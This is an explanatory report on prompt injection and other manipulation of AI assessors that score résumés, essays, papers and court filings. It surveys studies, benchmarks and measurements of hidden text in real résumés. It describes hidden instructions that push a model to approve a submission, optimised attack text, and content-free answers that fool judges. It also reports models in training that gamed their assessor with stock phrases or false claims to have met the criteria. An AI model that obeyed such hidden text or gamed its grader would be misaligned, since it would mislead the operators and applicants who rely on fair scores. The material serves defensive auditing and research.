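# Manipulation of AI systems that assess résumés, student work, grant proposals and legal documents

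## How an AI assessor reads a submission, and how hidden text reaches it

An automated assessor uses a large language model (software that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) to score, rank, classify or summarise a document. Employers use these systems on résumés, teachers use them on essays, and some judges and clerks have started to use them on court filings. The submission (the résumé, essay, grant proposal or brief being assessed) comes from someone with a stake in the result.

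The person who submits a document decides what goes into the file. It can contain hidden text, which software extracts but a human reader cannot see on the page, and the model may give that text as much weight as the rest. Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means placing text in material a model reads in order to change what the model does. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or email that the model processes, as hidden text in a submission does.

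### From upload to decision

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment of a résumé into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, shortlisting and a final decision by human recruiters. Hidden text in a PDF résumé enters at the parsing stage.

Parsing starts with extracting the text from the file. A PDF holds character codes and drawing commands. To display a page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the matching shape. To extract text, other software takes the same codes and works out which letters they stand for, usually from separate tables. The machine-readable characters in the file are its text layer. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) stresses that display and extraction are separate by design, because the separation supports searching, copying and accessibility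 tools. But the PDF standard, which predates the use of language models to read PDFs, does not require the displayed page and the extracted text to agree.

What a person sees in a document and what a computer reads can differ for innocent reasons. Schlegel's *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a judge's blog post about court filings, describes this in scanned briefs. The judge looks at a picture of each page, while the computer reads a layer of text behind it that character-recognition software produced from the picture.

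Submissions can be manipulated because people rarely compare the page they see with the text the model receives. A recruiter who opens the PDF sees the page, while the model gets extracted text that, as Liu and Ming point out, does not ordinarily appear on anyone's screen. They built test files around 25 kinds of mismatch between the two and tried them on seven commercial language-model services. Every service exposed its model to at least 12 of the 25. The same model could also receive different text from the same file depending on whether the file was submitted through a web chat, a cloud provider or a programming interface. The document-reading software therefore matters more here than which model is used, and an auditor who asks only about the model misses the more important component. Some systems turn each page into an image for the model to read, so that its input is closer to what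 a person sees. In one commercial product that Liu and Ming tested, this protection worked for some files but not others.

After extraction comes the comparison with the job description, and Punzi and colleagues describe three generations of method. The oldest counts shared keywords and gives rarer words more weight. The next converts the résumé and the job description into vectors, long lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A common score is then the cosine of the angle between the two:

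$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the résumé's vector, *b* is the job's vector, and a value near 1 means a close match. In the newest method, a language model reads both documents, and a single prompt can cover extraction, comparison and scoring.

A prompt is simply the text the model receives. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research framework for résumé screening, it contains a persona for the model to adopt (an expert in supporting job-hunters), an instruction, a set of criteria and a few example résumés. The résumé under evaluation follows. Reduced to the score alone, the framework's formula is

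$$Y = E(T, C, X, R)$$

where *E* is the model, *T* the task, *C* the criteria, *R* the examples, *X* the résumé and *Y* the score. The operator chooses *T*, *C* and *R*. The applicant writes *X*. A grading system would have much the same form, with a marking scheme for *C* and an essay for *X*, and in both cases one of the inputs that determine the score belongs to the person who wants it to be high.

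A person may or may not then look at the submission. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined this in hiring. More than 30 employers volunteered evidence for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. They tended to use automated tools early, before direct human contact, and often for jobs that attract many applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company that received around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Most of these employers thought of their tools as decision support because managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand.

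*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same ICO report, includes a case study of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated decisions, and it concluded that many employers are likely making decisions of this kind. It did not audit any employers, so the report has no figure for how common these decisions are.

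Courts have no shortlist, but a summary can influence a judge in the same way. Schlegel imagines a sentence the judge never saw causing a first-pass summary to lean towards one side's argument, or an automated check to pass a defective filing. He offers this as a thought exercise and says he hopes it proves unnecessary.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the weakness with an example from recruitment. A developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

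Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and for nearly thirty years attackers have typed SQL commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that developers can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted component that an outsider can manipulate into using its authority, in this case the power to give a score, on the outsider's behalf.

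Developers label the parts of a prompt with markers that show which words come from the operator, which from the user and which from an outside source such as a web page, and they train the model to rank the operator's words above the others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels work as developers intend. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels, then trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

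They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, which included the model's own working-out. On average, the classifier gave the working-out an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. The result depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the label. The gardening test used one model, but they report the same pattern in others. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a changed architecture, traces part of the problem to an earlier step, where a standard model converts a word into the same numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data.

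Models do not obey every command they come across in a document. Ye and colleagues also hid plain commands in web pages that a model had to summarise, and these succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on all but one of the models. They suspect, though, that the models resist because training taught them to recognise familiar attacks, which would be little evidence that they can tell who wrote what. If so, a good result against known attacks is weak evidence about new ones. The experiments tested chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), not graders or résumé screeners, but graders and screeners use the same kind of model. If an operator pastes the résumé into the same message as the instructions, the model does not even have a label to separate the two.

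### Orders, additions and ordinary self-promotion

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the recruitment company hireEZ, distinguishes two kinds of hidden text. Instruction injection is a command to the assessor to reach a particular conclusion. Data injection adds content for the assessor to count, such as a list of skills, an extra qualification or the requirements of the job advertisement, but contains no command.

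Instruction injection works only on a model that confuses data with instructions, so it has no effect on a system that only counts keywords or compares vectors. Data injection works even on a model that keeps the two perfectly apart, because the model would still read a hidden skill as a skill and credit the applicant with it. Defences that separate instructions from data therefore address only instruction injection. Zhang and colleagues suggest a practical reason why data injection might work better for an applicant. Many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education before they score it, and a hidden instruction is probably dropped at that point, whereas a hidden skill is placed in the skills field. They did not test this hypothesis.

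Data injection is also the older technique. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and job-related text in résumés from 2019, before screening with language models was common, and they think it was aimed at conventional parsing and keyword search. Hidden instructions became useful with language models, which can follow them.

Not everyone counts data injection, the older trick of hiding keywords, as prompt injection. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI grading, defines prompt injections as hidden instructions only. The definition matters when comparing figures, because a count that includes hidden keywords measures different behaviour from a count of hidden instructions alone. Software designed to detect commands will also miss a hidden list of programming languages.

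Both kinds of hidden text differ from persuasive writing because they leave the recruiter and the AI judging different documents. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of how language models judge seniority from résumés, observes that applicants often present themselves strategically, with positive framing and some embellishment. A recruiter can see an inflated job title, discount it, and ask about it at interview, but can't do this with hidden text. The problem remains even when the hidden text is true, such as a list of skills the applicant really has. A visible lie is also dishonest, but employers dealt with such lies long before this software existed.

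### The preprints of July 2025

People demonstrated the technique on web pages before using it in submissions. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, recalls that in early 2023 a researcher got Microsoft's Bing to treat him as an expert on time travel. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, credits Arvind Narayanan with a similar demonstration in March 2023 and writes that job applicants soon took up the technique.

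Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) drew wider attention to hidden text in research papers. The newspaper found 17 papers containing hidden text that directed AI tools to review them favourably, all on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before formal review. The lead authors belonged to 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the hidden text inappropriate and said their paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A co-author at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it.

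Lin repeated the search and found 18 papers with hidden instructions, but none on four other preprint archives. He regards 18 as a minimum, because authors may remove such text before they post a public version. He rejects the Waseda defence that the text was a trap for lazy reviewers, since a trap would not need to ask for praise. Schneier, a security writer, called the practice an obvious extension of hiding instructions in résumés. Lin argues that other systems that process documents automatically are vulnerable in the same way.

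### Three questions for every setting

The importance of this weakness in hiring, grading, grant review or law depends on whether people try to exploit it, whether their attempts change the model's output, and whether they change the final decision.

Evidence that people hide prompts in submissions shows little about whether those prompts change an AI's output or the final decision. The preprint searches show that authors tried, but in a small test by Lin, hidden prompts did not change the output when he had explicitly asked the model for criticism. Zhang and colleagues examined nearly 200,000 résumés for hidden text but could not determine whether it affected who got an interview, because their data did not record decisions and they chose not to experiment on live hiring systems. A high risk ranking also does not show that attacks are common. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP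 ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded cases.

Each question also needs its own kind of study. Researchers can count attempts in a collection of real submissions. Measuring an effect on the output requires an experiment that runs the same submission with and without the added text. The effect on the final decision is the hardest to study, because researchers have to follow a submission past the score to what a person decided. Suppose hidden text lifts a résumé from red to green in the ICO's example. The manager then reads it closely, without seeing the hidden text, and may well reject it. But if the number of green places is limited, another applicant has dropped to amber or red, and the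 manager may never read that applicant's résumé.

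## Testing whether an assessor can be manipulated, and what general tests have found

Most published tests of assessors compare the results for the same submission with and without injected text. The tests differ in how many times they repeat each run, what they count as a success, and how closely their setup resembles a system that an employer or school would use. The reported figures depend heavily on those choices.

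### Setting up the test

The auditor needs submissions that cover the usual range of quality, with many close to the pass mark or shortlist cut-off, where a small change in score can alter the decision. For each one, the auditor makes a copy that differs only in the injected text and submits both versions the way an applicant or student would. If the live system accepts PDFs, pasting text into a chat window is a poor substitute because it tests the model but not the document-reading software.

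Two more copies help explain the result. One shows the injected text on the page. If the visible text raises the score and the hidden text doesn't, the model is vulnerable, and the file-reading software is probably not passing the hidden text to it. A software update could remove that protection. The other copy contains hidden text about as long as the injection but unrelated to the assessment. Some assessors' scores change when a submission merely gets longer, and this copy separates that effect from the injection's.

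Each version needs several runs, each in a fresh session so that nothing carries over. The auditor should use the operator's exact prompt and test more than one model, since a result for one model may not hold for its replacement. The auditor should also decide before the first run which outcome matters, such as a pass, a place on the shortlist or a move from red to green, because at least one of a dozen outputs will probably change by chance.

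### Measuring the effect

Suppose the auditor tests *N* submissions, and submission *i* scores $s_i$ as written and $s_i'$ with injected text. The attack success rate is the share of submissions that do better with the injected text:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i' > s_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the score rises and 0 otherwise. Some studies define success differently, for example as beating a better answer, so readers have to check what a published rate counts.

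The average score improvement is the mean change as a share of the scale:

$$\text{ASI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i' - s_i}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, an average rise of one point is an improvement of 25%.

Where the assessor ranks candidates, the auditor can use rank gain, the number of places a candidate rises:

$$\text{RG}_i = r_i - r_i'$$

Here $r_i$ is the candidate's place before the injection and $r_i'$ the place after it, with 1 as first place. A résumé that moves from 12th to 4th has a rank gain of 8, and eight other candidates each drop one place. How much a gain matters depends on the length of the shortlist. If an employer interviews ten people, a candidate who rises from 11th to 10th gets an interview, but one who rises from 60th to 30th does not. The formula also assumes that only one candidate injects text. If several do, some of their gains cancel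 out.

### Random variation can look like success

Language models often give different scores to the same document, which can inflate the measured success rate of an attack. Suppose an auditor has a model grade 200 essays as written and again with injected text, and 60 of them get a higher mark the second time. The attack success rate is 60/200, or 30%, but some of those 60 essays might have got a higher mark without the injected text.

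The auditor then has the grader mark the 200 original essays again, with nothing added. This time 56 get a higher mark, 56 a lower mark and 88 the same mark. The grader's own variation therefore produces a "success rate" of 28% without any attack. That leaves 2 percentage points, or four essays, for the injected text to explain, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The useful figure is the difference between the two rates:

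$$\text{excess success} = \text{ASR}_{\text{injected}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{rerun}}$$

AI assessors' scores vary enough between runs to affect tests for manipulation. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded the same 435 exam scripts four times. Any two runs gave a script the same total out of 40 in 67.5% of cases. The changes centred on zero, so if rises and falls were equally common, about one script in six got a higher mark on a rerun. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports more noise in two small OpenAI models. Across 50 repeated trials, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the assessor rather than from differences between the answers.

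Operators sometimes try to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, but this doesn't always work. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three repeat gradings of 15 Thai bar-exam answers at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement among a model's gradings, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

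Averaging several runs reduces noise but not consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that models were highly consistent but wrong, each in its own direction. Such bias matters less in a manipulation test, which compares scores with and without the injected text. If a grader marks every essay two points too harshly, the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

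An uninjected rerun is even more necessary when an auditor tests only low-scoring submissions, because some of them scored low by bad luck and will tend to score higher on a second run whatever the auditor adds. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a test of AI peer review, injected text into papers that had first scored below 8 and counted how many then scored higher. With GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, scores rose for 96.43% of papers from one conference and 25.84% from another. Noise is unlikely to explain the first figure but could account for much of the second. The study also counted how many papers reached a score of 8, which is closer to the outcome an author cares about.

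### A small average can hide large jumps

Suppose two hypothetical graders mark the same 100 essays from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. Their marks don't vary at random, and both fail the same 20 essays as written. With injected text, Grader A gives six of the failing essays 30 extra points each, enough for all six to pass, and leaves the other 94 marks unchanged. Grader B gives every essay 2 extra points, which is enough for only one failing essay to pass.

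| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 6% | 100% |
| Average score improvement | 1.8% | 2% |
| Failing essays that now pass | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A student who is about to fail has much more to gain from manipulating Grader A, even though the averages are almost the same and the success rate is far higher for Grader B. An auditor therefore has to report how many submissions cross the cutoff that decides the outcome, and look at the largest individual score increases as well as the mean.

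Averages can hide ordinary instability in the same way. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the result (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

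### Short phrases, and the research that followed

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) describe *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* as the first study of whether adversaries could manipulate this kind of assessor. They had models rate summaries and chat replies before and after adding the same short phrase to every text. A four-word phrase raised the average score given by FlanT5-xl, a small open model, from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chat replies.

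The phrases had much less effect when the model compared two texts, raising the altered text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison is harder to manipulate because one phrase has to work against every possible competitor. The phrases that had raised scores on FlanT5-xl had mixed success on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. FlanT5-xl was a weak assessor, with a correlation of only about 0.25 between its overall scores for summaries and human ratings. Because its scores depended so little on quality, it may be easier to manipulate than a model an employer would choose now.

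*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) examined 863 works on the security of AI assessors and selected 45. Its table of attacks covers nine studies, some with very high success rates. Shi and colleagues, for example, used computer-optimised text to make an assessor select their chosen answer in 89% to 99% of trials.

Several of the attacks in the survey need access that an applicant doesn't have. One study corrupted 1% of an assessor's training data and tripled the score of the attacker's model. Another changed the marking criteria in ways that reviewers did not notice. These results matter to an operator deciding who may edit a marking scheme, but they don't measure what an applicant can do with a résumé. The survey also covers an experiment in which Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks inside the submission with attacks on the assessor's own instructions. The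 attacks on the instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average, so any figure that mixes the two overstates what an applicant could achieve.

Maloyan and Namiot tested five models on four tasks. Attacks succeeded at average rates of 50% to 68% against the open models, which anyone can download and run, and 27% to 44% against the commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Both commercial models are now old.

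### What a large benchmark found

The broadest test is a benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025, since revised). It covers 15 attack methods and 13 models, on tasks that include translation, summarisation, code, logic and mathematics. For each task, they produced a deliberately poor answer and checked by hand that it was poor. They then measured whether an attack could raise the poor answer's score, and whether it could make the assessor prefer that answer to a good reference answer.

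In translation, the strongest attack succeeded in 94.55% of scoring trials and 51.06% of comparisons. Neither figure means quite what it seems to. In the scoring trials, Li and colleagues adjust for changes in the quality of the text itself, as measured by separate software:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i' - s_i}{10} - (q_i' - q_i)$$

*q* is the quality of the text on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds when $d_i$ is above zero. The adjustment is sensible because a text that has improved deserves a higher score. But an attack also counts as a success if the injected text makes a translation worse and the assessor's score stays the same, so the 94.55% is not the share of poor translations whose scores rose.

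The figure for comparisons counts how often the assessor fails to choose the good answer, with each pair shown in both orders. An assessor that always chose the first answer would fail half the time without any attack. The 51.06% could therefore reflect successful manipulation or an assessor that has become confused and is choosing by position. In either case the poor answer wins far more often than it should, but a cheat gains much less from a confused assessor than from one that follows the cheat's instructions.

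An attack can succeed often but move the score only slightly. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time on average, one of the higher rates, but the average adjusted shift was equivalent to just over one point out of ten. GPT-4o had the smallest average shift. Attacks succeeded least often against JudgeLM-13B, a model built for assessment, averaging 62.26% but ranging from 26.67% to 95.83% depending on the attack. Li and colleagues found no kind of model that was consistently robust, and models designed to reason at length had no clear advantage.

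The success of attacks also depends on the task. In comparisons, three of the attacks succeeded on average in 74.0% of trials on summaries of code and 69.6% on summaries of text, but in only 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that an assessor can more easily mistake a superficial trick for quality when the criteria are partly subjective. Essays, résumés and grant proposals are more like the summaries than the mathematics, so tests with one right answer may understate how easily assessors of these documents can be manipulated.

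The wording of the operator's prompt had some of the largest effects in the benchmark. One attack on Mistral-7B succeeded in 37.50% of translation comparisons with one standard template and 96.25% with another, Arena-Hard. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack never succeeded with Arena-Hard but succeeded in 73.33% of comparisons with a third template, from Google. No template was safest for every model, so an auditor can't assume that a result obtained with one prompt holds for another.

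Li and colleagues also tested both versions of PAI-Judge, a commercial service on Alibaba's cloud platform. They could see only the scores it returned. Six standard attacks barely changed the scores, and an attack they adapted using the service's own scores had no stable effect. When they also padded the adapted answer with irrelevant text, the scores varied widely with the amount of padding, although the answer's errors remained. The standard version's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, while the more advanced version's reached about 8 with one amount of padding and fell to about 1 with others.

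Li and colleagues present this only as a case study of one answer on one platform. It shows that the service's scores could be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that a cheat could control them, because someone who submits once cannot know whether the padding will produce an 8 or a 1.

### Hidden text in simple arithmetic

Most of these experiments insert text directly into the prompt. *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used PDFs instead, so it also tested the software that reads the documents. Each file contained one or two questions that any of the models should get right, such as 1 + 2. The researchers gave six models a clean file, a file with a hidden instruction to choose a particular answer, and a file with the same instruction visible.

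GPT-4o gave whatever answer the hidden text specified, including options that did not exist. The hidden text seemed to make no difference to DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 almost always answered correctly despite it. Visible instructions worked more often, misleading DeepSeek-V3 on most questions and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on some.

The colour of the text made a difference, which is odd because black and white letters have the same codes and the model receives only extracted characters. A likely explanation is that some of the services dropped the hidden text, or treated it differently, before the model received it. If so, DeepSeek-V3's apparent resistance came from the file-reading software rather than the model.

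The study also shows why an auditor needs to test clean files. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "false" when asked in a clean file whether 1 + 2 = 3. It gave the same answer when a visible instruction told it to, so an auditor who had skipped the clean file would have counted a successful attack. DeepSeek-V3 chose an option that was not on the page when given a file that supposedly contained no injection. Either the table has an error or something had carried over from an earlier trial. The experiment had only a handful of questions and one recorded answer for each combination, so it can show that hidden text sometimes works but can't reliably show how often.

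### Manipulation without commands

An assessor can also give undeserved high scores to text that contains no instructions and hides nothing. This weakness differs from both instruction injection and data injection, and a scan for hidden text won't reveal it.

An experiment by Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, is a well-known but only partly relevant example. They submitted the same irrelevant answer to every question in three benchmarks that used GPT-4 to assess chatbots. The answer achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of the best verified models on both.

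The winning answer had no useful content, but it contained instructions and imitated the layout of the assessor's prompt. Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed answers containing only self-praise or a request to win, and these won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. The experiment is strong evidence that a worthless answer can win, but it also suggests that flattery alone was not enough to fool GPT-4.

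Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a clearer case by accident while training a model that was rewarded whenever an assessor accepted its answers. The model stopped solving problems and produced only stock opening phrases, which the assessor kept accepting. They then tested ten such responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on five sets of questions. Each time, the assessor was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it.

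| Assessor | Average share of empty responses accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Having the assessor reason first and taking a majority vote of five runs did not reliably fix the problem either. This reduced the larger model's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

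More recent assessors vary widely in how easily they are fooled. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open assessors with 14 kinds of content-free answer on 471 mathematics problems. xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems, and a Qwen model released in 2026 accepted essentially only one kind. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted two kinds on more than 60% of problems. It judged ordinary answers more accurately than the older model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but the older model accepted those two kinds much less often. An operator who chooses an assessor for its accuracy on honest work could therefore end up with the one that is easier to fool.

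Lyu and colleagues then trained a small model with the assessor as its only source of reward, to find out which weakness it would exploit first. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the weakness with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced that kind of answer at the start, and how often the assessor accepted it. The acceptance rate alone predicted the right weakness in only 6 of the 12. This suggests that a modest weakness many people stumble on could cause more trouble than a severe one hardly anybody finds, though the parallel with people is loose because applicants don't get thousands of attempts with immediate feedback.

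Other ways to gain marks look more like ordinary writing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims to have met the marking criteria as training progressed, even when the required explanation was missing, and the assessor could give these answers high scores. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), Yang, Hooi and colleagues changed the style of texts while preserving their meaning. They report a success rate above 65% and gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale, although their method relied on repeated feedback from the assessor.

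Applicants have always polished their prose, so it is hard to call a change of style cheating. The fault is in the assessor, which gives higher scores for something the operator didn't mean to reward. An auditor can test for this fault by submitting a blank document, an off-topic one and one that only praises itself, none of which should score well.

### From the laboratory to a live system

A high success rate in a laboratory doesn't show that the same attack would work on a deployed system. Researchers usually know the prompt, or can at least retry after a failure. An applicant typically submits once, to an unknown model with an unknown prompt, and may never learn the score. The deployed system may also remove hidden text, sort the document into fields before scoring it, or pass it to a person who rejects it.

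Injections that people have placed in real documents seem to succeed much less often than those that researchers design. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8% of the time. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest rates, and formats that preserved the page's structure reduced them. These injections were on web pages, not in submissions, so the 8% figure can't be used as an estimate for hiring or grading, but it is far below 94.55%.

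A system can resist a few simple attacks and still be unsafe. An auditor who had stopped after the six standard attacks on PAI-Judge would have judged it safe. Attackers who know a system's defences and design around them could do better still, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The first attacks an auditor tries are also likely to be familiar ones, which Ye and colleagues suspect models have learned to recognise.

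A small test can also miss a real weakness by chance. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With 100 trials and a true success rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so 100 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, the attack would succeed for about 15 of every 500 applicants who used it. Running one injection on one résumé 100 times doesn't count as 100 independent trials of the system, because it shows only how the assessor treats that injection in that résumé.

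## Hidden text in résumés: how common it is

Working with hireEZ, Zhang and colleagues ran a detector over 196,682 real résumés. It flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed intended to influence automated screening. The researchers describe their study as the first large-scale measurement of prompt injection in a widely used application.

The researchers sampled about 5,000 résumés a month from Applicant Match, a hireEZ product that matches candidates to jobs. They also used résumés from several companies' applicant tracking systems, the software in which employers store and manage applications.

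| | Applicant Match | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Data injection, as a share of those flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Instruction injection, as a share of those flagged | 9.5% | 4.3% |

### Few of the résumés contained instructions

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained added content (data injection), not commands. Hidden lists of skills were the most common kind in both datasets. Other applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

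Few of the résumés with hidden text contain hidden instructions. In the Applicant Match data, 9.5% of 993 do, or about 94, and in the tracking-system data, 4.3% of 1,037 do, or about 45. Together that is roughly 140 résumés, or 0.07% of all those studied (one in 1,400). *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the study, puts the share of résumés with "hidden instructions" at 1% or more. By the study's breakdown, that is about 14 times too high, because most of the 1% is hidden keywords and similar content.

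About 0.11% of résumés in the newer dataset contained hidden instructions, compared with 0.04% in the older one. Zhang and colleagues think this may indicate growth, but it may also reflect the difference between the two sources. They report this figure only for each dataset as a whole, so readers can't check whether hidden instructions became more common from year to year.

About 60% of the hidden instructions combined several well-known tricks, and another 28% were simple requests. The researchers found no optimised attack text, which a computer search tunes against a particular model and which often looks like nonsense to a person. Shi and colleagues achieved their very high success rates with text of this kind, which no applicant in this collection is known to have tried. The detector could have missed a few cases, because it uses a language model to classify hidden passages as deliberate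 or accidental, and the model might mislabel nonsense as a file-conversion error.

### The rate fell while the count rose

In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the Applicant Match data, which begin near the peak, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% by late 2025. A single month's figure is unreliable, because with 5,000 résumés and a true rate of 1%, the measured rate could vary by chance from about 0.7% to 1.3%. But the rate fell in both datasets over roughly the same period.

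Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that applicants then became warier of being caught. Both explanations are guesses based on timing. They also write in their abstract that prevalence "increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which fits 2024 but not 2025.

Kingery reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Those are the first and last months of the Applicant Match data, so the figure probably refers to the study's estimate of how many résumés with hidden text passed through that product each month. The researchers calculated it by multiplying each month's rate by the product's total volume:

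$$\text{count} = \text{rate} \times \text{volume}$$

For the number of résumés with hidden text to rise sevenfold while the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, the total number of résumés must have grown about 10.5 times. If the product handled 10,000 résumés in the first month and 105,000 in the last, for example, the number with hidden text would rise from 150 to 1,050, even though applicants had become a third less likely to use it.

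Growth in applications explains only part of such an increase. Paoli (2025) reports in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’* that applications submitted through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby cited by Axios (2026). Neither rise comes close to tenfold in 16 months, so most of the growth probably came from employers making more use of hireEZ's product. The sevenfold figure matters for hireEZ's workload, but it isn't evidence that applicants are turning to the technique.

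Higher application volume may also explain why recruiters feel that hidden text is spreading. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), a career strategist at ResumeBuilder.com said it was more common than she had ever seen. If the rate stays at 1% while applications per hire rise from 100 to 291, a recruiter will receive about three résumés with hidden text per hire instead of one.

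Volume may not be the whole explanation. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that recruiters, companies and candidates said hidden prompts for chatbots took off in 2025. The overall rate could still have fallen that year if hidden keywords declined by more than hidden instructions grew.

### Is 1% a lower bound?

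Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound, on the grounds that the detector must have missed some cases. But it also raised false alarms, which push the estimate the other way. From a manual check of a sample, they put its precision at 86.1%, meaning that about 14% of the flagged résumés were not real cases. Most of the false alarms were design elements or leftovers from templates. Removing them gives

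$$\frac{2{,}030 \times 0.861}{196{,}682} \approx 0.89\%$$

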